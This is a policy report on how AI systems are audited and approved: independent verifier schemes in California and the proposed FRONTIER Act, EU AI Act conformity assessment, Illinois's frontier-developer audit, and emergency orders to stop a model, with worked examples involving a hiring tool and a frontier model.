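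Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must develop the criteria and application process by 1 January 2028. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free of the assessed company's control.

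An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but the IVO may still hope for more work next year, and the company can give or withhold that work without breaking the rule.

The agency must also set procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Clearing a dangerous system could count as evidence of incompetence, but it is not a separate ground.

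Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the final law gives them less reason to do so than an earlier version of the bill did. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a legislative history, shows that under the earlier version, courts hearing a lawsuit over harm would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Developers that expect to pass are the most likely to volunteer. Even in Gujarat, where the law threatened factories with closure for not submitting an audit, roughly 30% submitted none in a given year. Some said they were exempt, but the data suggest that the most polluting factories were especially likely not to submit one under the old system.

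The second law, AB 1405 (final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), covers auditors who check whether companies have the internal controls, processes or systems they need to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out such an audit without joining a public registry run by the same agency. An auditor registers by supplying information such as its certifications, the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It doesn't have to pass an exam, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

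Registered auditors must follow rules on independence:

- They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a safeguard that they designed for the client.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a job with significant responsibility for the matter under audit.
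- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit.

Earlier versions of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor could apply to the client within days of finishing. That could make a young auditor reluctant to upset a company that pays several times as much as auditing does. But the 12-month ban might have discouraged talented people from becoming auditors.

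Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence and reporting requirements by following their profession's standards. Those standards are older and more detailed than anything in AI auditing, but an accountant who follows them may know little about how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities in testing. The state accountancy board, not the agency, investigates complaints against these accountants.

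Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to respond. The agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' fiscal analysis, *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors split a $5 million cost equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could easily afford but a small nonprofit might not.

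Neither law requires the state to repeat a random sample of auditors' work. California will rely mainly on disclosure, independence rules and the threat of removal. The old Gujarat system also had qualification rules and a threat of removal, but its auditors still filed false reports. California's auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, so an investigator could at least reconstruct a suspicious audit.

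### Licences under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO. To get a licence, an applicant would have to give the Commerce Department a plan that describes its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe and check fixes, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The department would have to find every element adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assessed met the bill's standard. The applicant would also have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry.

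The bill lets the department define that independence. A strict definition could exclude anyone who recently worked for a developer, which would rule out many of the people who best understand frontier models. Under a loose one, the department could license a consultancy that gets most of its income from developers. The developer would still choose which licensed IVO to hire. Section 5, which covers these assessments, sets no minimum contract length and doesn't require a developer to explain why it replaced an IVO.

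The department would have to revoke a licence if it found that:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or failed to meet its other duties;
- a material change compromised its independence;
- new technology made its methods obsolete; or
- models it had verified proved inadequately protected against catastrophic risk.

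An IVO could keep its licence in the last case by showing that it had identified the failure in a report and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry them out. This is fair to a verifier whose client ignores good advice, but it could also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness so that any later failure would already be in a report. Requiring the fixes to be adequate limits this somewhat, since a vague recommendation to improve security wouldn't be enough.

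The threat of revocation works better when leniency is more likely to be discovered. Suppose an IVO's licence is worth $30 million, and being lenient would keep a client who brings it $10 million in profit over five years. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the IVO gains by being lenient. If the regulator instead has a 20% chance of repeating the IVO's work each year, and would always discover the leniency when it did, the chance of discovery over five years is 67%. The expected loss is then about $20 million, which is more than the profit from keeping the client.

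The bill would allow such checks. The department could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, and it could demand the supporting evidence. But it wouldn't have to do either, and the bill doesn't require someone other than the original IVO to do the repeat assessment. Regular checks by a rival IVO or by government scientists would be much closer to the Gujarat system. Another AI bill, the ASSURE Act, would adopt a different part of that system by having the state assign evaluators.

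Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, because a single claim could bankrupt them. But an IVO that was merely careless would risk only its licence and its reputation.

### Should verifiers compete?

Supporters of the IVO model, such as Daniel King, want several licensed verifiers to compete. Fathom, which has spent two years developing the model, makes a similar case in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. A verifier with a better test for hidden misbehaviour could win clients without waiting for a regulator to rewrite its manual. One verifier might also detect problems that another's methods miss.

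Duflo and colleagues report signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even under Gujarat's old system. A developer might likewise pay extra for a strict verifier if its customers or insurers could tell strict verifiers from lenient ones. But most factories in Gujarat wanted, and usually got, a cheap report that showed them within the limit.

Critics expect developers to seek out lenient auditors in the same way. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares companies that fund their own evaluators with companies that pay for their own credit ratings, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012), an earlier draft of the Gujarat paper, notes that 80% of the bundles of debt that Standard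 & Poor's gave its top rating in 2005–2007 had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009.

Bad forecasts of the housing market could explain some of those failures. A study the draft cites gives stronger evidence of a conflict of interest. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Theoretical work also suggests that competition can inflate ratings, especially when an agency receives part of its fee after giving the rating. New York's attorney general made the agencies collect payment upfront in 2008. But that, like SB 813's ban on result-based fees, doesn't stop a client from going elsewhere next time.

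Fathom accepts part of this criticism. It thinks verification of catastrophic risks should be compulsory, and that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. A lenient verifier is less useful to a company that volunteers, because the company wants a certificate that customers will trust, but a company that has to be checked may just want the cheapest and easiest pass.

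Developers have proposed different solutions. Anthropic's June 2026 framework calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditors. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. A single body would leave developers no choice of verifier, but the industry would still fund it, and there would be no rival to notice its mistakes.

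Nguyen and colleagues propose that only funders outside the industry pay for writing the standards, while AI companies could pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. The companies would commit funding for several years and tie it to access, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

Competition could be useful if verifiers competed for something other than the developer's approval. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, auditors could earn more by being accurate but not by pleasing a factory. A regulator could similarly license several AI verifiers, assign them to developers for fixed terms, pay them from a levy on the industry and give more work to those whose findings held up. The verifiers would still have a reason to invent better tests. The hard part would be judging whose findings had held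 up, because catastrophes are rare and experts disagree about what to measure.

### Who can do the work today

No official register shows how many organisations can audit a frontier model. Organisations that have tested these models with developers' cooperation include METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and Gray Swan, along with government institutes in Britain and the United States. Nguyen and colleagues write that no public or private institution has evaluated frontier AI at scale. They consider people with the right skills the scarcest resource, since much of the expertise has moved into private companies.

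METR has relied on donations and avoided taking payment from developers for its evaluations. Gray Swan sells tests to developers. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, has raised money from investors, including Anthropic in 2025. Taxpayers fund the government institutes. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Commerce Department would have to decide whether a small investment by one developer disqualifies a verifier from assessing that developer's rivals.

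The number of experts needed depends on how much each assessment covers. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is using six people for four months, or 24 person-months, to study one set of questions. The FRONTIER Act would require a report on each very large developer at least every six months. If eight companies qualified and each report took as much work as Apollo's pilot, the country would need about 32 full-time assessors. If each report had to cover ten subjects of that size, the country would need about 320. That would be a small profession, but it is still a lot of people to hire away from companies that can pay them more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest offering scholarships in exchange for service and creating stable careers that don't lead straight to a job at a developer.

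Auditing hiring tools requires less specialised staff. A competent statistician can compare pass rates, and accounting firms and consultancies already know how to check a client's records. Judging whether a score predicts job performance takes other skills, but many people at employers and universities have them.

The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for the shortage. The duty to hire an IVO wouldn't begin until the department had licensed the first one with room for a client, and the largest developers would then have up to a year to hire one. If only one IVO qualified, every covered developer would have to use it, and the department would find it hard to revoke its licence. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they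 are from the industry.

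## Approval before a system goes on the market

An audit has the most force when a company can't sell its product without passing one. The EU AI Act will partly work this way. A company won't be able to put a high-risk AI system on the market until a conformity assessment has shown that the system meets the Act's requirements. But in many cases the company will do the assessment itself, and the requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

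### The hiring tool, step by step

Suppose the retail chain with 20,000 applicants a year is in the EU and buys its scoring tool from a software firm. The Act calls the firm the provider and the chain the deployer, and it places most of the duties on the provider.

The firm first has to classify its tool. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt from the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's worked examples, however, this exemption doesn't cover a system that evaluates jobseekers and directly affects which of them employers see. A tool that hides everyone who scores 70 or less does that. Recruiters make the final choice, but according to Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk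 AI*, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes it.

The next requirement is risk management, for which the firm must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and the firm makes that judgement itself. The Act sets no maximum gap between the pass rates of men and women, so the firm could call a gap of nine percentage points acceptable and explain why, although discrimination law might still forbid it.

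Testing for bias against ethnic minorities or disabled people can require sensitive personal data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets providers use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. Providers must keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These rules protect the people whose data is used, but could prevent an outside auditor from repeating the test.

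The firm records all this in technical documentation that covers the tool's design, training data, test results and limitations. Small companies can use a simplified form. The tool must also keep logs, and recruiters must be able to understand and overrule its scores.

The conformity assessment for a hiring tool is called internal control, and it does not require anyone outside the provider to review the documentation. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that it developed the tool as documented.

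The firm then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that also appears on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in an EU database. A retailer that sees the mark on a hiring tool knows that the provider has vouched for the tool but can't tell whether anyone else has checked it.

Outside scrutiny comes after the sale, through market surveillance. The firm must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. National authorities can demand documents from the firm, order it to fix or withdraw the tool, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. If a developer such as OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the European Commission's AI Office would supervise the tool instead.

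A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the tool's compliance or alters its purpose. Adapting the tool to decide which employees to dismiss would count. A system that keeps learning after its release can change without a new assessment as long as it stays within limits that the provider documented at the start. For example, the firm might declare that it will retrain the tool every month on recent applications. If the chain itself substantially modified the tool, it would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

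### Which systems need an outside assessor

*Article 43*, an entry in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, sets out who may assess which systems. The Omnibus has since revised the rules for regulated products.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and other Annex III uses except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
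| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration, asylum or EU bodies | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

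It is therefore wrong to say that the Act requires independent audits of high-risk AI in general. Of the eight areas in Annex III, only biometrics can require a notified body, the kind of private certifier that approved PIP's breast implants. (The EU does require yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act.)

Even in biometrics, outside assessment may become less common. A provider needs a notified body if no harmonised standards exist or if it has applied them only in part. Once the standards are complete, a provider that follows them can assess itself. This makes some sense, because a detailed standard written by experts leaves a company less room to set itself an easy test, but the company still decides whether it has followed the standard.

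The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI to a product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the law covering the product already lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess it themselves, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to hiring tools and the other Annex III uses without a new law. It would have to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether the notified bodies could handle the work. The effectiveness of internal control will be hard to judge if nobody regularly repeats the providers' own assessments.

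The Omnibus also removes the provider's choice of assessor in a small group of cases, probably mainly involving biometric systems. Normally a provider may choose any notified body. But if the AI Office supervises a system that needs third-party assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can withdraw the work at once if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly, so this resembles only part of the Gujarat reform.

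### The timetable in December 2026

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied from August 2026 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The stated reasons were late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. The Omnibus also moved industrial machinery out of the Act's main regime and into machinery law, where matching AI requirements must be added by August 2028.

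Most of the harmonised standards are still in development. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Following harmonised standards creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a system meets the requirements the standards cover unless there is evidence that it doesn't. This presumption applies only once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal.

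The people who write these standards will decide much of what the Act leaves open, such as how to test a hiring tool for bias. Their work is therefore politically important, but it happens in technical committees that few voters have heard of. In November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about the process.

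It is unclear how many notified bodies EU countries have designated under the Act, but there are signs of a shortage. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that approve these bodies. As a temporary solution, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in them too, if the authorities have checked the bodies' independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

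Biometric systems have no such shortcut, because the certifiers who assess them must be designated under the Act itself. If the standards are still unfinished in December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body, and there may be few to choose from.

The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If the firm sells even one copy of its hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without a conformity assessment. It has to comply only once it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Without this exemption, companies would have to reassess thousands of existing products at once. But the exemption rewards firms that launch just before the deadline, and it may discourage a firm from redesigning its tool to remove a bias it has discovered.

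Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The extra time helps companies if the standards arrive before the new deadline, but otherwise there will be the same case for another delay in 2027.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose models are regulated separately, with no conformity assessment, notified body or CE mark. Their providers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

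Most leading developers have signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how to meet these duties. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Under the code, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It must give the evaluators enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test questions without permission.

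A company doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the code's risk assessment. The second is when it searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

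The exception for similar models avoids pointless repetition, but it relies on the developer's judgement that two models are similar. Gray Swan's results for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon show that closely related models can behave quite differently. Developers could also end up using the exception for failed searches often, because few organisations can examine a frontier model.

Signing the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards can do that. The Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. A company that signs must send the AI Office a safety report around the time it releases a model, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

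The Commission can intervene afterwards. Besides obtaining information and evaluating models, it can ask a provider to change course. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of request:

- measures to meet certain of the provider's legal duties;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

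A provider that ignores one of these requests can face the same maximum fine as a provider that breaks its duties under the Act. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the provider. If the provider promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make those promises binding and close the matter. This could fix problems quickly without going to court, but the model may stay on sale during the talks.

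Known use of these enforcement powers has been modest so far. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. There has been no public report of the Commission restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

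In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if needed, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify the computing power and test results that developers report, because the most demanding duties currently depend on developers' own declarations.

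Rules that apply when a product reaches the market can also miss harm that begins during testing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that The New York Times found enforcement was unclear for the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Even a strict approval process at the point of sale would have come too late to prevent the breach.

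### Medical devices and Vietnam's law

Medical regulators have more experience approving AI software in advance, and they tie the evidence to a stated use. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The program correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

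The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who hadn't already been diagnosed with the eye disease. It excluded pregnant patients, in whom the disease can progress quickly. Doctors therefore knew which patients the evidence covered. To sell the program for another eye disease, the maker would need new evidence.

Many AI devices reach the US market through a less demanding test, in which their makers show that the devices are substantially equivalent to an existing one, often without a new clinical trial. For software that changes, the FDA can approve a plan in advance that describes future changes and how the maker will test them. The AI Act has a similar rule on planned changes, except that the provider of a hiring tool approves its own plan.

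In Europe, a notified body must already assess most diagnostic software under medical-device law. From August 2028, that body will also check whether the software meets the AI Act's requirements. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that companies worry about the overlap and that speakers at an industry conference in Barcelona called for a simpler system.

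The medical approach would suit a hiring tool fairly well. The firm could specify the job, the country and the kind of applicant, and show that high scorers did better work. A retailer that bought a tool tested on shop assistants would then know that the evidence didn't cover warehouse managers. Frontier models are much harder to fit into this system because people use them for thousands of tasks. A regulator would have to approve each use, or approve a claim about the worst the model could do in any use.

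Vietnam has a broader approval rule, which came into force earlier than the EU's. Its AI law, which took effect in March 2026, requires a conformity assessment before anyone puts a high-risk system into use, and another after a significant change. The prime minister decides which systems are high-risk and which of those need a certificate from an outside body. Providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves or hire an assessor. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance.

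The hiring tool would therefore need an outside certificate in Vietnam only if the government put it on the list. A government can change a list much faster than a legislature can amend a law. This helps it respond to new dangers, but also lets it quickly remove a system if an influential company complains.

### Is approval worth the wait?

The argument for prior approval is that the first people exposed to an unsafe system shouldn't have to discover the problem themselves. This is especially important for hiring tools, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they failed and so can't alert a regulator. However, requiring approval also delays every safe system.

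Suppose 100 employers each want to introduce a different hiring tool, and each receives 20,000 applications a year. Ten of the tools are unsafe, and without prior approval nobody notices for two years. With prior approval, an audit catches 80% of the unsafe tools and passes 90% of the safe ones, as in the earlier example. Employers keep their old methods while they wait for approval, and afterwards if their tool fails the audit.

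| Applications over two years | Screened by unsafe tools | Screened by safe tools | Screened by old methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior approval | 400,000 | 3,600,000 | 0 |
| Approval takes one month | 77,000 | 3,105,000 | 818,000 |
| Approval takes six months | 60,000 | 2,430,000 | 1,510,000 |

A six-month approval process spares 340,000 applicants from an unsafe tool, but 1.17 million applicants miss out on a safe one. The process is worthwhile if an unsafe tool harms an applicant at least 3.4 times as much as a safe tool helps one, both compared with the old methods. With a one-month process, the threshold falls to about 1.5, so a regulator can strengthen the case for requiring approval by working faster. If the safe tools are no better than the old methods, applicants lose nothing by waiting.

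Self-assessment avoids most of the delay, but it probably catches fewer unsafe tools, because the provider loses money if its product fails the assessment. The provider still has to write down what it did, which gives an inspector something to examine later. This may also make a dishonest firm more careful, to a degree that depends on how likely an inspection is.

Approval also costs small firms more per customer. If an outside assessment cost €100,000, a firm with 1,000 customers would need to charge each of them €100 extra, while a firm with ten customers would need to charge €10,000 extra and might leave the market even if its tool was better. Simplified paperwork for small companies helps, but a biased tool harms applicants just as much when a small company makes it.

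Tests that quickly go out of date are a greater problem for frontier models. If a developer kept up the pace at which Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, it would finish two newer models before a six-month approval process ended. Companies might respond by releasing fewer models with larger changes between them, which could make each release riskier. Approving a range of planned changes in advance would reduce the number of reviews, but nobody can reliably predict which new abilities a frontier model will gain from further training.

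Yet the reason for checking in advance is also strongest for these models. An employer can, at least in principle, stop using a biased hiring tool and reconsider the applicants it rejected. Nobody can undo a mass-casualty attack, and a developer that has released a model's weights publicly can't recall the copies. Under current EU rules, a company will need a conformity assessment before selling a new hiring tool from December 2027, but a developer can release a frontier model without anyone's approval.

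## Audits of frontier developers and orders to stop a model

Developers in the United States don't need anyone's approval to release a frontier model. Three states regulate the largest developers, and one of them, Illinois, will require a yearly audit from 2028. Bills in Congress and California would add stronger checks and let officials order a developer to stop selling, using or training a model.

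### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It was the third state law on frontier developers, after those of California and New York, and the first to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The audit duty covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on a model but hadn't begun to sell it would not qualify.

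This is a compliance audit. The act requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, and each year a third party must check whether the developer has substantially complied. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the auditor must also report on:

- any material departure from the requirements, the reasons for it, and how the developer could improve;
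- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them real authority;
- the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed, and any conflicts of interest.

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, Cooley, describes AI audits more broadly, as also verifying whether safeguards work. The act only partly supports this reading. An auditor may need to test a safeguard to find out whether the developer applied it, but the act doesn't require auditors to judge whether the developer's risk thresholds are strict enough.

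The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its text before final passage, would require a developer to publish a summary of the audit's findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer would also have to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general by then. Officials who asked for the report would get only the redacted version. Because the developer makes the redactions, officials would have trouble telling whether it had hidden an embarrassing finding or a trade secret.

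An unfavorable audit can't stop a deployment. The attorney general can sue a developer that broke its own framework, but the fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company that must be audited, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The closest thing to a permit is a yearly registration, which starts in January 2027 and depends on paperwork and a fee rather than safety.

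Developers may worry more about publication than about the fine. Customers and investors can read the summary, and Cooley warns that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practice.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require an audit. Both make large developers describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. As Latham & Watkins point out, this is a policy that the developer writes for itself. The three laws otherwise have much in common:

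| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

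### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would add an adequacy assessment to a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from their discussion draft of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. They released that draft on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), but hadn't formally introduced it by December.

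The U.S. House of Representatives sent the bill to two committees the same day. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to work on it in September and, after the Hugging Face breach, to add rules on containing models. The bill was still in committee in early September. Committee approval would not have guaranteed a vote of the full House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't become law before a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

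The adequacy assessment would apply to very large developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would hire a licensed verifier (an IVO) to judge whether its safeguards keep catastrophic risk below the model's expected benefits. The results would go to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, on a fixed timetable:

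| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At least every six months | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. |
| 14 days after the developer gets the report | The developer tells the IVO in writing how it has carried out, or will carry out, the recommended fixes. |
| 7 days after that reply | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. |
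| 30 days after the developer gets the report | The developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report. |

The IVO also has duties between reports. If it learns something that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must send a supplementary report within seven days. The developer then has seven days to reply, the IVO has seven more to give its opinion, and both documents must reach the Under Secretary by day 21. If the IVO finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

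Suppose that on 1 March 2029 a very large developer releases the imagined frontier model, which can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. It publishes the required report on the model's risks the same day. The developer doesn't need the IVO's approval, and no official has to read the report before the release.

On 1 June the IVO reports that the safeguards are inadequate and recommends limiting the hacking features to vetted users. On 15 June the developer replies that it will vet new customers but not existing ones. On 22 June the IVO gives its opinion that this isn't enough. The developer meets every deadline and sends everything to the Under Secretary on 1 July. By then the model has been out for four months and is still on sale to existing customers.

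The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to reply to the IVO or for misleading the Under Secretary. But the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to make the fixes the IVO recommends. The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, so the consequences of an inadequate rating would depend largely on those rules. If the rules were weak, the main pressure on the developer would come from publicity and the risk that officials would use their emergency powers.

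### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer to suspend or restrict the training, sale or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary wouldn't need a referral from an IVO. An order could be narrow, for example blocking one feature or one group of customers. Unless the order stated otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the original model's outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

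The process would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate to allow it. The order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts.

The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would run the hearing, which limits how much this process protects the developer.

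A final order would require a written finding that states its factual basis. It would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 more each time by making a fresh finding on the current facts. The Secretary would have to lift any order once the risk had passed. A developer could ask for an order to be lifted on that ground and would get an answer within 14 days.

The developer couldn't go to court until there was a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. After a final order, it would have to sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, the judge would consider whether the Secretary had lawful and sensible reasons, not whether the judge would have made the same decision. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended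 it.

To continue the example, suppose the IVO concludes on 10 July that criminals are using the model to prepare an attack on a power grid, and that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Last day for the IVO to refer the matter to the Secretary |
| 14 July | The Secretary issues a provisional order without notice |
| 24 July | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
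| 23 August | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if the developer asked on 24 July |
| 28 August | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 26 November | A final order issued on 28 August lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

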